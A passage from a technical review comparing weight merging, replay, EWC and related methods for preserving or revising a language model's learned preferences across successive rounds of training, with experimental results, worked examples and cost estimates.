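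Loss on general text, however, rises about 4 to 19 times as much after merging as after replay. A rise of 0.390 means the probability the model gives to each correct next token falls by roughly a third on average, and a rise of 0.082 means a fall of about 8 percent. This measure may favour replay, because the test text came from the same sources as the replayed text, but it also covers far more than a set of multiple-choice questions.

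Merging looked better when the developer was willing to have the model learn less of the new text. On German with Qwen3.5-9B, a merge with a coefficient of 0.6 had a loss of 1.853 on the new text, and its accuracy fell by 2.0 points. The run with 65 percent replay had a loss of 1.867, and its accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The merge did better on both measures, but its loss on general text rose by 0.188, compared with 0.007 for replay.

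Thede and colleagues also proposed a method, Replay on Demand, that adjusts replay during training. For each update:

1. Draw twice as many examples as the update needs, half of them old and half new.
2. Score the old examples by how far their loss has risen since the start of training.
3. Score the new examples by how far their loss exceeds that of a model already trained on the new text.
4. Train on the half of the examples with the highest scores.

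Old examples score zero at the start, so replay begins only when the model starts to forget. By the end of training, old examples made up 19 to 32 percent of each batch. On both Nemotron tasks, this method beat the 0.8 merge on all three measures. On German with Qwen3.5-9B, the model trained with replay learned the new text better than the merged model (1.790 against 1.809) but lost more accuracy (6.1 against 5.1 points). Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data instead, and this substitute protected mathematics and reasoning less well.

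### Learning the update on an earlier model

In ordinary interpolation, the update comes from training the same model whose abilities the developer wants to preserve. Wu and colleagues propose learning it elsewhere, in a method they call grafting:

1. Take a checkpoint from earlier in the finished model's training, which they call the donor.
2. Fine-tune the donor on the new data.
3. Subtract the donor's original weights to isolate the update.
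4. If necessary, cancel the changes that would most disturb the finished model's existing behaviour.
5. Scale the update and add it to the finished model.

Without step 4, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{finished}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{donor, trained}} - \theta_{\text{donor}})$$

Wu and colleagues explain why the starting point matters with a small model made of two experts, one for an old task and one for a new task. A gate decides how much each expert contributes to an answer. They assume that further training on the old task makes the gate rely more on the old expert, even for inputs from the new task. If the old expert's share on those inputs is $\varepsilon$, then training on the new task changes the two experts in the ratio

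$$\frac{\text{change to old expert}}{\text{change to new expert}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Learning the new task on the donor disturbs the old expert less than learning it on the finished model. The old expert has a 10 percent share in the donor, so it changes about a ninth as much as the new one. In the finished model, its share is 40 percent, so it changes two thirds as much.

Experiments with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released many intermediate checkpoints, support the idea. The pretrained base model was a better donor than the checkpoint after supervised training, which was better than the one after DPO. Using any of the three worked better than fine-tuning the finished model directly. Some checkpoints from earlier in pretraining were better still, but the gains were uneven. Wu and colleagues note that an older donor is easier to train but differs more from the finished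 model, so its update is less likely to fit that model.

In one test, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on solutions to 1,533 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. Grafting did better than ordinary fine-tuning on new problems of this kind and on three older sets of competition problems. It also beat self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution. Ordinary fine-tuning became much stronger when they interpolated the fine-tuned model with the original, so part of grafting's benefit came from plain merging.

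They also taught the model 1,125 invented facts. When step 4 cancelled 0.1 percent of the update's directions, the model answered 99.5 percent of reworded questions correctly and stayed about as good at competition mathematics as before. Fisher-weighted merging failed to teach the facts at all because the importance scores for the old task outweighed those for the new one.

These results do not show whether grafting would preserve broad abilities. All the tests of old abilities were competition mathematics, and every method got some practice on that task because the training data for the invented facts included the 1,533 mathematics solutions. Wu and colleagues did not compare grafting with replay or try it on preference pairs. One could adapt it to preference pairs by training an earlier policy on the new pairs with DPO and adding the update to the current policy. A similar idea had mixed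 results in the experiment described above, which merged policies trained separately on three groups of preference data.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how thoroughly each study tuned the merge coefficient. Lin and colleagues tested a range of values, while Hsiao and colleagues tried one setting per method. When Thede and colleagues trained Nemotron on German, a coefficient of 0.2 preserved all of the test accuracy but kept only about a third of the improvement on German text. A coefficient of 0.8 kept 97 percent of the improvement but lost 5.2 points of accuracy. A study that tried only one of these values could conclude either that merging prevents forgetting or that it barely helps. Replay also needs tuning. In the same setting, raising the share of replayed data from 17 to 65 percent cut the accuracy loss from 6.7 to 2.9 points.

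How well merging works also depends on the distance between the models. OpenThinker3's repetitive output after merging would be expected if the straight line between the two models crossed a region of high loss, though Harmon and colleagues did not measure this. In their Qwen2.5-Coder merges, linear interpolation and SLERP gave quite different results at the same setting. This may be another sign of distance, since the two methods nearly coincide for similar models. But the amount of training does not by itself reliably predict whether two models can be merged. Thede and colleagues' models trained on about 12 billion tokens, and their losses still changed smoothly from one merge coefficient to the next. Testing a few merged models is a safer way to find out.

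Coverage is harder to judge than Lin and colleagues' explanation suggests. In Thede and colleagues' legal experiment, the run with 20 percent replay used about 1.2 billion unique tokens of old text. That is about 0.006 percent of the roughly 20 trillion tokens used to pretrain Nemotron, well below the 0.13 percent coverage implied by Lin and colleagues' token counts, but replay still did at least as well as a comparable merge. The share of the old data in the buffer therefore seems to matter less than whether the stored examples exercise the abilities the developer wants to keep. Hsiao and colleagues replayed questions and answers much like those in their tests, and Replay on Demand selected more text from the sources the model was forgetting.

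Coverage is usually less of a problem in sequential preference training, because an earlier norm comes from a known dataset. A developer who kept that dataset can store several percent of its pairs for replay. Replay's poorer result in Lin and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence against using it to preserve earlier preferences.

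## What happens when new preferences contradict old ones?

Merging and EWC do not distinguish between norms that people still hold and norms they have since rejected. Stored preference pairs let a developer keep the current norms and change the rejected ones. The main experiments on changing norms have not compared these methods, so part of this argument relies on simple calculations.

### Norms to keep and norms to drop

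*The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to cope with severe anxiety. The model declined and suggested a professional under the old policy, but under the new one it should offer breathing exercises, recommend talking to friends and mention a helpline. Later training should remove the old refusal but keep the model's refusal to help with fraud.

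Backward transfer does not distinguish between forgetting an old preference and correctly replacing it. If a developer reverses the rule behind 20 percent of the pairs in an old test set, a model that follows the new rules perfectly will get those pairs wrong, and its score on the old labels will fall from 100 to 80. A model that ignores the new rules will still score 100 and appear to have forgotten nothing. To avoid this, the developer can relabel the old test set or report separate scores for the rules that should survive and those that should not.

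Some methods build the same assumption into training. *φ-DPO* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2026) trains models that work with images and text on preference pairs in which the preferred output retains earlier learning and the rejected one shows forgetting. This makes sense for its tasks, such as science questions and reading text in images, because the right answers have not changed. In the anxiety example, it would reward the old refusal.

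People may still hold an older norm that new preferences contradict. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that values differ between domains and cultures, so a single averaged preference model may be wrong for everyone. They also ask whether safety rules should outrank newer preferences about less important matters. A developer has to settle such questions before choosing a training method.

### One contested pair

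Old and new preference labels may favour different answers to the same prompt. If 70 percent of the pooled labels favour the answer that follows the new norm, a reward model trained on all of them fits a preference probability of 0.7 for that answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in its favour. More new labels increase this probability only slowly, since reaching 0.95 would take 19 new labels for every old one.

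Suppose the developer merges an old reward model with a gap of −2 and a new one with a gap of +2. If rewards are linear in the weights, a merge with coefficient $m$ on the new model has a gap of $4m - 2$. An even merge gives a gap of 0, or a probability of 0.5. A merge with 70 percent of the new model gives a gap of 0.8, or a probability of 0.69, almost the same as pooling.

The difference appears when the models have also learned another norm that should be kept. Suppose the old model favours the right answer on that norm by 3, and the new model, which has partly forgotten the norm, favours it by only 1.

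| New model's share | Contested pair: gap | Chance of preferring the new answer | Surviving norm: gap | Chance of preferring the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Every step toward the new norm weakens the old norm that still applies. With stored data, the developer can reverse the old labels on the contested pair, keep the other labels, and train on the reversed and unchanged labels together, so the model can learn the new norm without losing the old one that still applies.

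EWC has the same difficulty as merging. Suppose the reward gap on the contested pair equals a single weight. The old model's Fisher information is then 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.105. Training on the new label with a penalty strength of 1 produces a gap of 0.85, which happens to match the result of pooling. If the developer raises the strength to 10 to protect other norms, the gap stops at −1.26, and the model prefers the new answer only 22 percent of the time.

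Replaying old labels without relabelling them also trains the model on the rejected norm, but giving them a low weight limits the harm. If the contested pair has equally many old and new labels and each old one counts a tenth as much, the fitted probability of preferring the newly favoured response is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent.

A modest reward gap can make a policy give one answer almost every time. The optimal policy under RLHF's objective multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the new answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pooled gap of 0.85 multiplies those odds by about 4,800. DPO on the pooled labels has the same optimum. The policy's behavior therefore depends more on which norm has the majority of labels than on the size of that majority, and the old norm usually has the majority soon after a rule changes.

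Repeated merging eventually removes a rejected norm if every round trains the new one again. With equal-weight merges, the gap on the contested norm goes from −2 to 0, then 1, then 1.5. But a norm that still holds fades at the same rate if later rounds don't train it.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a formula of the same form to describe a personal assistant's changing model $M$ of its user's values $V$:

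$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)M(t) + \lambda V(t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the speed at which the assistant updates. If values drift steadily, $M$ settles $1/\lambda$ steps behind them, or five steps when $\lambda$ is 0.2. In the paper's mathematical model, the assistant also pulls its user back toward $M$. A strong, fixed pull can stop people from adapting when circumstances change, which the paper calls value lock-in. The result comes from simulated populations, not trained language models, so it gives a reason to care about outdated norms but doesn't estimate how often the problem would occur.

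### When most of the labels are out of date

*Right Now, Wrong Then*, which introduced the simulated drift mentioned earlier, tests a simple remedy called non-stationary DPO. It multiplies the loss on each pair by $\gamma^{a}$, where $a$ is the pair's age in time steps and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so older pairs count less.

In one experiment, *Right Now, Wrong Then* trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 pairs spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labeled the pairs before a chosen step, and a second, with different preferences, labeled the rest. When the change came at step 81, the second model labeled only a fifth of the pairs, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ that fifth carries about 65 percent of the total weight.

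Ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences when the change was recent and affected nearly all pairs. The discounted version was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate on the current preferences. When the two reward models disagreed on 70 percent of pairs or fewer, the methods performed about equally well. In another test, opinions drifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted version was more than 60 percent accurate, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

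However, discounting weakens every old pair, including those that reflect a norm people still hold. After 99 steps, a pair about refusing to help with fraud would keep 0.6 percent of its weight. The developer could exempt such pairs, since the old data is still available, but the experiment did not test this, nor did it include merging, EWC or replay.

Keeping outdated preferences can be worse than keeping none. *TEPA* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that store user preferences in an external memory. After users fully reversed their preferences, an agent that kept every old entry succeeded 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for an agent without memory. The memory held text rather than weights, but a replay buffer has a similar weakness, because the old preference pairs most relevant to a changed norm are the ones that contradict it.

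### Relabel, delete or keep

Reversing old labels is not always right, because both stored answers may break the new policy. One of the policy changes that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested forbids the model to describe homeopathic remedies, which the old policy did not mention. If both answers to an old question describe one, neither should win. Their method, TRACE, therefore has a stronger model check both answers and sorts the pairs:

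1. If the old winner still complies, keep the pair and penalize changes in the model's outputs on it.
2. If only the old loser complies, swap the labels and train on the reversed pair.
3. If neither complies, make both answers less likely, or have a model write a better one.

The first step resembles logit distillation on stored pairs, restricted to norms that should survive. Merging has no equivalent of the other two.

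*TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Afterwards, 70.7 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses complied with the new policy, compared with 52.2 percent for a simpler method that relabelled pairs and trained with DPO. Without the sorting, compliance fell to 58.1 percent. Removing the penalty on kept pairs raised compliance to 71.5 percent but lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 70.2 to 64.1. A model judged compliance, so the percentages depend on how well it applied the policy.

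Training with DPO on a full set of new labels still worked better than TRACE. In the 2025 experiments, human annotators preferred the fully retrained model's responses to TRACE's in 68.2 percent of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF. Wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional scenario succeeded 27.3 percent of the time against TRACE and 11.3 percent against the retrained model. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not compare TRACE with merging or EWC.

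Deleting pairs is safer than reversing them when the labels are unreliable. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) found that removing suspect pairs generally led to better alignment than flipping their labels, because some of the flagged labels were correct and others came from prompts too vague for either answer to be better. A known change of policy is different because the developer knows why the old label is wrong. Leaving contradictions in the data is harmful. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that DPO on the full pooled dataset performed much worse as the share of conflicting preferences grew, while selecting pairs before training kept performance steady.

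Deleting contested pairs also does not remove a norm that the model has already learned, and stating the new policy in the prompt may not be enough to override it. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gave two models a new content policy in the prompt and examined cases where it conflicted with their original decisions. Under one policy, the models kept their original decision in 20.0 to 49.1 percent of these cases, depending on the model and subject. When a stricter policy required Llama-3.1-8B to reject medical claims it had accepted, it changed its decision only 10.2 percent of the time. A developer who deletes contested pairs should therefore either retrain from the common starting model or add new pairs that teach the replacement norm.

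### Damage without direct contradiction

New preferences can weaken old ones even when no label has changed. The two-stage DPO experiments by Bhandari and colleagues mostly concern norms that the model should keep. Their helpfulness and harmlessness datasets shared less than 1 percent of their prompts and had no pairs with reversed labels. The table again reports the percentage of test pairs on which the policy improved on the base model.

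| Training order | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 1 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 45.3 | 83.9 |

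The score on the first objective fell in all four runs but stayed above the neutral 50 percent, so only part of the gain was lost. The scores of 41.1 and 38.1 show that helpfulness and harmlessness already conflicted before the second stage started. Training on harmlessness first left both scores about two points higher than the reverse order did, though with one run per order this could be chance.

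The averages hide much larger changes in individual pairs. Later training on honesty slightly raised the instruction-following score but weakened the preference for the better response on about a fifth of the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training roughly doubled the average reward margin on helpfulness pairs, from 0.62 to 1.23, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. The share of pairs above the base model fell from 67.3 to 57.4 percent.

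Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the pairs by how strongly the policy preferred the right answer after the first stage. When harmlessness followed helpfulness in the first dataset, the strongest quarter lost the most, an average of 0.093 in log-probability per token, while the weakest quarter lost nothing. Some fall in the strongest quarter is likely simply because it was selected for high scores. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for EWC, which gives such confident pairs little protection. In the instruction-following and honesty runs, however, the strongest quarter gained the most. Developers checking for lost norms should therefore look at individual pairs, especially those the model used to get clearly right.

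### Can a merge select what to keep?

A merge can use a different coefficient for each layer. Suppose the contested norm in the earlier example depends on one layer and the surviving norm on another. Taking the contested norm's layer from the new model and the surviving norm's layer from the old one would give the right answer on both pairs, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. But real norms often share layers, and no one can tell from the weights which norm people have rejected. SafeMERGE, described earlier, corrects layers that have moved away from the model's original alignment, so it could restore an outdated refusal along with the useful ones.

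Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, measure compatibility from the weight changes alone. For a layer's updates $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, they compute $A = \Delta_1^\top \Delta_1$ and $B = \Delta_2^\top \Delta_2$, which record the directions in which each update acts and how strongly. Leaving out small constants and a projection onto shared directions, the conflict is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}A + \operatorname{tr}B - 2\operatorname{tr}\big((A^{1/2}BA^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)}{\operatorname{tr}A + \operatorname{tr}B}$$

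where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical updates score 0. For example, the updates $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ act in unrelated directions and score 1.

This measure can miss contradictions between norms, which is a serious flaw here. The updates $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ are exact opposites, but multiplying each by itself removes the sign, so they score 0. A new round that exactly reversed an old norm would therefore appear fully compatible with it. The angle between gradients does reflect opposition, and Wang and colleagues found that the two measures pointed to different parts of the model.

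The conflict measure did track forgetting in ordinary tasks. Across Qwen3 models and four training methods, the mismatch between new updates and the model's current state had a rank correlation of 0.59 with forgetting, where 1 would be a perfect match. Update size had a correlation of 0.48, and conflict between pairs of updates had a correlation of only 0.30.

They then built a merging method, GCWM, that needs no stored data. It merges the updates once as they are and once after adjusting them to a shared average of their directions, then blends the two results in each layer. Layers with more conflict get a larger share of the adjusted merge. The table compares final accuracy after training on 14 academic subjects in turn, or on mathematics and then code.

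| Method | Qwen3-8B, subjects | Qwen3-14B, subjects | Qwen3-14B, maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.2 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| EWC | 60.4 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Replay (FOREVER) | 59.6 | 66.5 | 75.9 |
| Localize-and-Stitch merge | 62.4 | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| AIMMerging | 62.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| OPCM merge | 61.9 | 66.6 | 72.9 |
| GCWM | 63.7 | 67.8 | 74.3 |
| Joint training | 65.3 | 68.6 | 74.6 |

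GCWM beat the other merging methods that store no data by about one point. It also beat replay on the subjects, but not after training on mathematics and code. The conflict measure may explain little of this lead, because using the adjusted merge equally in every layer lowered accuracy by less than half a point on the smallest model. All of these tasks have fixed right answers, so Wang and colleagues show that merging can combine compatible skills more carefully, but they did not test whether it can drop one norm and keep another.

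Merging gives developers more control if they keep a separate LoRA adapter for each dataset, because they can leave an outdated adapter out of the next merge. This works only if the model learned nothing else worth keeping from that dataset, which is unlikely for a broad set of safety preferences.

### Nine centuries of changing values

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied changing norms in *ProgressGym*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, and used the models as stand-ins for people of the time. An AI system then learned from each century's preferences in turn.

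The PG-Follow task scores how similar a system's values are to those of the current century, measured on 19 dimensions and added up over the centuries. Unlike with backward transfer, a system earns no credit for preserving a norm that people have dropped. Qiu and colleagues compared continuing training from the previous century's system with restarting from the original model each time. Continuing scored higher with DPO (7.03 against 6.91), but restarting scored higher with RLHF (4.28 against 3.58).

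Qiu and colleagues also tried to anticipate changes in preferences by extending the trend in stored preference labels for the same pairs of responses. With RLHF, the best version raised the PG-Follow score to 6.75, but with DPO it did slightly worse than following the newest labels. They call the results exploratory, and their historical models reproduced past values imperfectly.

ProgressGym did not test merging, replay or EWC, so it does not show how they compare when norms change. Its restarted systems trained only on the newest century's preferences, so they are not an example of full retraining. A direct comparison would need to sort old preference pairs by whether their norms survive and score the two groups separately.

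## Do merging and replay work better together?

Adding merging to replay has usually raised scores on ordinary tasks such as classifying text or images, but the combination still needs stored data. Much less evidence comes from preference data. LifeAlign, described earlier, adds a merge-like step to replay of preference pairs. A 2026 report on a commercial model describes a pipeline that combines merging, replay and DPO, but its final scores do not show how much each contributed.

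### Why the two might complement each other

Merging only shortens a weight update, whereas replay can change its direction. In the two-weight example from earlier, the total loss was 1.84 for replay at one tenth weight and 1.67 for the best merge without replay. Merging the replay-trained model with the old one, using a coefficient of 0.59, gives $(0.31, 0.57)$ and lowers the total to 1.20. Adding a plain squared penalty with $\lambda = 2$ to the same replay, instead of merging, gives a slightly lower total of 1.02, and full retraining gives 0.85.

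This gain depends on replay being too weak. With equal weight on old and new data, replay alone already reaches the best compromise in the example, so any merge with the old model makes the total worse. In real networks, merging may still help by averaging out chance effects of training, as it did for WARM's reward models.

### Merging once after each task

In *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, Hickok (2025) measured how much merging can reduce the amount of replay needed in image classification. The model first learned 600 kinds of image, then 20 further tasks with six new kinds each. After each task, Hickok merged the model's weights from before and after the task by interpolating between them, then started the next task from the merged model. Replay included a form of logit distillation. The table gives average accuracy on the 20 tasks after the last one, in percent.

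| Old images per new image | Replay alone | Replay and merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| 0.5 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.25 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| 0.1 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

Merging with half the replay gave better accuracy than full replay without merging. But merging raised accuracy by about two points at every replay level, while cutting replay to a tenth lowered accuracy by ten points with or without merging. Merging therefore added to the benefit of replay but could not make up for having very little of it.

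The paper's larger claim, that a developer can use 65 percent less replay without losing accuracy, also relies on a "consolidation" phase of training on old images alone after each task. With 35 percent of the usual replay, accuracy was 72.0 percent without merging or consolidation, 73.5 percent with merging and 73.8 percent with both, so merging accounted for most of the recovery.

Hickok also tried training a separate model for each task from the same starting point and then merging them all. This was competitive with two tasks but about five points behind with 20. Yang and colleagues recommended training policies separately on preference data before merging them, but they tested only three groups of data, so their advice may not hold over many rounds.

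### Merging repeatedly during training

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AIMMerging*, let the training itself determine when to merge. Their method works as follows:

1. Track how fast the weights are changing. If the rate is mostly rising, merge more often. If it is mostly falling, merge less often.
2. Check the loss on stored examples from earlier tasks at every step. If it passes a threshold three times, merge early.
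3. Before each merge, train on the stored examples for half as many steps as have passed since the last merge.
4. Return to the weights from the last merge, then add a share of the change from the new data and a share of the change from the stored examples.

The merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{last}} + \alpha_{\text{new}}\,\tau_{\text{new}} + \alpha_{\text{old}}\,\tau_{\text{old}}$$

where each $\tau$ is a weight change and the two shares add up to 1. For example, suppose the rate of change rose in two of the last three comparisons, and the stored examples triggered one of the three warnings that would force an early merge. The method then keeps two thirds of the change from the new data and one third of the change from the stored examples.

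Feng and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, with 1,000 training examples each. They then varied how much old data each method could store:

| Share of old data stored | Replay | AIMMerging |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71.2 | 77.9 |
| 5% | 72.4 | 78.9 |
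| 10% | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| 50% | 76.1 | 80.9 |

AIMMerging with 2 percent of the old data (20 examples per task) beat replay with 50 percent. It still requires stored data, however, because it uses the old examples to detect forgetting and repair it.

The replay baseline may also have been weak. In the main experiment on 15 tasks, its backward transfer was −15.4, compared with −1.8 for AIMMerging. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, a different replay method did at least as well as AIMMerging on Qwen3-14B.

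When to merge seems to matter less than whether to merge at all. On the 15 tasks, an earlier method that merged at fixed intervals scored 77.8 and AIMMerging scored 77.9, although AIMMerging forgot less. In another test, mostly of text generation, Feng and colleagues gave every method the same stored examples. Replay scored 35.6, a method that merges once per task scored 41.9, and AIMMerging scored 44.1. Merging once per task therefore gave about three quarters of AIMMerging's gain over replay. Hickok similarly found that merging after each task did about as well as keeping a running average of the weights throughout training.

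### Meta-experience replay

Meta-experience replay also merges during training, but on a fixed schedule. In the version that Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) tested in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, each batch mixes old and new text. After every 500 batches, the model goes back to where it was 500 batches earlier and keeps only a tenth of the change:

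$$\theta_t \leftarrow \theta_{t-500} + 0.1\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-500})$$

This rule is a merge with a coefficient of 0.1 and comes from Reptile, a method for training models to learn new tasks quickly. For small learning rates, Reptile approximately lowers the loss on each batch while increasing the dot products between the gradients of different batches. Mixing old text into the batches should therefore encourage updates that lower the loss on both old and new data. The theory is only a rough guide here because the weights can move a long way in 500 batches.

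Abbes and colleagues trained models on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. The table gives the average loss over the three languages for their largest model, which has about six billion parameters. The first column uses the loss on each language just after the model learned it.

| Method | Loss just after learning | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.37 | 1.47 |
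| Interpolation alone | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 25% replay | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 25% replay and interpolation | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 50% replay | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 50% replay and interpolation | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Combining merging with replay gave the lowest final loss at each replay rate. With interpolation, 25 percent replay beat 50 percent replay without it, though not in the three smaller models.

But the loss rose by about 0.1 with every method, so the final results were better because the models learned each language better, not because they forgot less. After the English stage, when there was no earlier language to forget, the English loss was 0.95 with 25 percent replay and interpolation, compared with 1.20 with replay alone. Replay did reduce forgetting in the smaller models, but adding interpolation reduced it further in only two of the eight comparisons across all four model sizes and both replay rates.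 The paper concludes that 50 percent replay with interpolation causes the least forgetting, but its loss tables do not support this.

These models learned to predict raw text. A developer could apply the same rule to DPO by interpolating every few hundred steps while training on old and new preference pairs, but the experiment does not show whether this would preserve earlier norms.

### Adding a penalty to replay

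A developer can also combine replay with a penalty for changing the model's outputs. Riemer and colleagues replayed open web text and penalized the KL divergence between the new and original models' outputs on the new task.

The experiments used LoRA adapters on Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The five tasks included simplifying text and writing headlines, and each had only 1,000 examples. The table averages the results over the four model sizes. "Ability lost" is the drop, in points, in the average score on six general benchmarks. "New skill gained" is how much more similar the model's answers became to reference answers.

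| Method | Ability lost | New skill gained |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Weak penalty (0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Replay and weak penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Stronger penalty (0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Replay and stronger penalty | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay with the weak penalty cut the loss of ability by more than 80 percent without reducing how much the model learned. The stronger penalty protected old abilities better even without replay, but the model learned less. A developer who cares more about old behaviour than new skill might prefer the stronger penalty alone.

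The penalty and replay probably complement each other because the penalty limits changes on prompts from the new task, while the replayed web text exercises broader language ability. More replay helped only slightly. With the weak penalty, three replayed examples for every new one reduced the loss of ability from 2.8 to 2.0 points, and seven did no better.

Riemer and colleagues did not test merging or use preference pairs. The closest equivalent to their method in sequential preference training would be replaying old pairs while penalizing changes in the policy's outputs.

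### A case from practice: Thomson

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted open-weight Qwen models for legal, tax and news work. The pipeline uses merging, replay and preference training at different points:

1. **Values.** Edit the weights to reduce unwanted responses on contested political topics, then train with DPO on pairs whose preferred answers follow a public set of principles.
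2. **Knowledge.** Continue pretraining on 200 billion tokens, about a third of them general replay data, then merge the result with the model from before this stage.
3. **Behaviour.** Train with DPO on new tasks and on "rehearsal" pairs meant to restore abilities that the earlier stages weakened. Follow this with DPO on research tasks and then reinforcement learning.

The developers did not have Qwen's original training data, so the replay text and the rehearsal pairs are both substitutes for it. The rehearsal pairs cover mathematics, safety, instruction following, science and several languages. Other open models wrote most of the answers, and a judge model ranked them.

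The clearest evidence for merging comes from the second stage. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate, the amount of text and the merge coefficient, then gave every version the same amount of later training. Heavy pretraining followed by a merge that kept less of the new weights beat lighter pretraining on both specialist and general tests. They also tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training on the same data. These methods limited the loss of general ability but weakened specialist learning to a similar extent. After later training, none of these models beat one that had skipped the extra pretraining.

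The data always included replay, so replay alone was evidently not enough at this stage. This is good evidence for combining replay with merging in a large language model, but the training at this stage used text rather than preference pairs, and the comparison measured skills rather than norms.

The third stage does use preference data. After the first round of DPO, scores rose by 9.1 percent on multilingual tests, 5.1 percent on reasoning, and 4.5 percent on safety and values. They fell by 2.9 percent on coding and 3.3 percent on writing. The rehearsal pairs covered languages and safety but had no separate coding set, which fits this pattern. But the round also trained on many new pairs, so the rehearsal pairs may not explain all of the gains.

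The larger model's political neutrality score rose from 51.5 percent in the original Qwen model to 85.3 percent after the first stage and 97.3 percent at the end. The new values clearly survived the later training, but reinforcement learning had also rewarded answers that followed the principles, so measuring the merge's contribution would require comparing neutrality scores just before and after it.

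The first stage also appears to have weakened a norm the model had learned earlier. On adversarial safety tests, the larger model's score fell from 95.9 to 78.8 percent after the values training, then recovered to 93.4 percent in the finished model. The share of unsafe requests refused, a simpler measure, fell by only 0.8 points after the first stage, so it didn't capture most of the damage. The later stages included safety pairs and a safety reward as well as the merge, and any of these could have produced the recovery.

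## What does each method cost in computation, storage and retained data?

Full retraining takes the most computation, but for an eight-billion-parameter model the extra cost could be as little as a few thousand dollars over ten rounds. Storage is cheap for most methods. The cost of keeping people's data is harder to estimate, because privacy law, licences or withdrawn consent can force a developer to delete preference pairs even if they take up very little disk space.

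### Ten rounds of new preferences

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 preference pairs in each of ten rounds, trains for one pass over the data each time, and releases a new model after every round.

| Method | Calculation | Pairs processed |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 10 × 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| EWC, with Fisher information from 500 pairs a round | 1,000,000 + 9 × 500 | 1,004,500 |
| Replay of 10,000 old pairs a round | 1,000,000 + 9 × 10,000 | 1,090,000 |
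| Replay of as many old pairs as new ones | 1,000,000 + 9 × 100,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Full retraining | 100,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) | 5,500,000 |

Replay starts in the second round, so it happens nine times. EWC also needs only nine Fisher estimates, because a tenth would be used only in an eleventh round. For each estimate, the developer has to square each pair's gradient separately, which is slower than ordinary training, but 500 examples were almost enough in van de Ven's image experiments. Using every pair instead would bring EWC's total to 1.9 million.

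After $n$ rounds, full retraining has processed $(n+1)/2$ times as many pairs as merging. This ratio is 5.5 after ten rounds and 10.5 after twenty. A developer can slow this growth by retraining less often. For example, a developer who retrains fully in rounds five and ten, and trains only on new pairs in the other eight, processes 500,000 + 1,000,000 + 800,000 = 2.3 million pairs.

Published estimates of the computation replay needs agree with the table. Hickok describes simple replay as doubling the computation for continual learning. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* likewise counts twice the computation per step when old text fills half of each batch. When old text fills a quarter, computation rises by only a third. In the same paper, 25 percent replay was a better use of computation than a larger model, but increasing replay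 to 50 percent was not. Hickok's largest saving on image classifiers was 65 percent less replay, with help from merging. If that saving carried over to preference pairs, equal-sized replay would need about 1.3 million pairs instead of 1.9 million.

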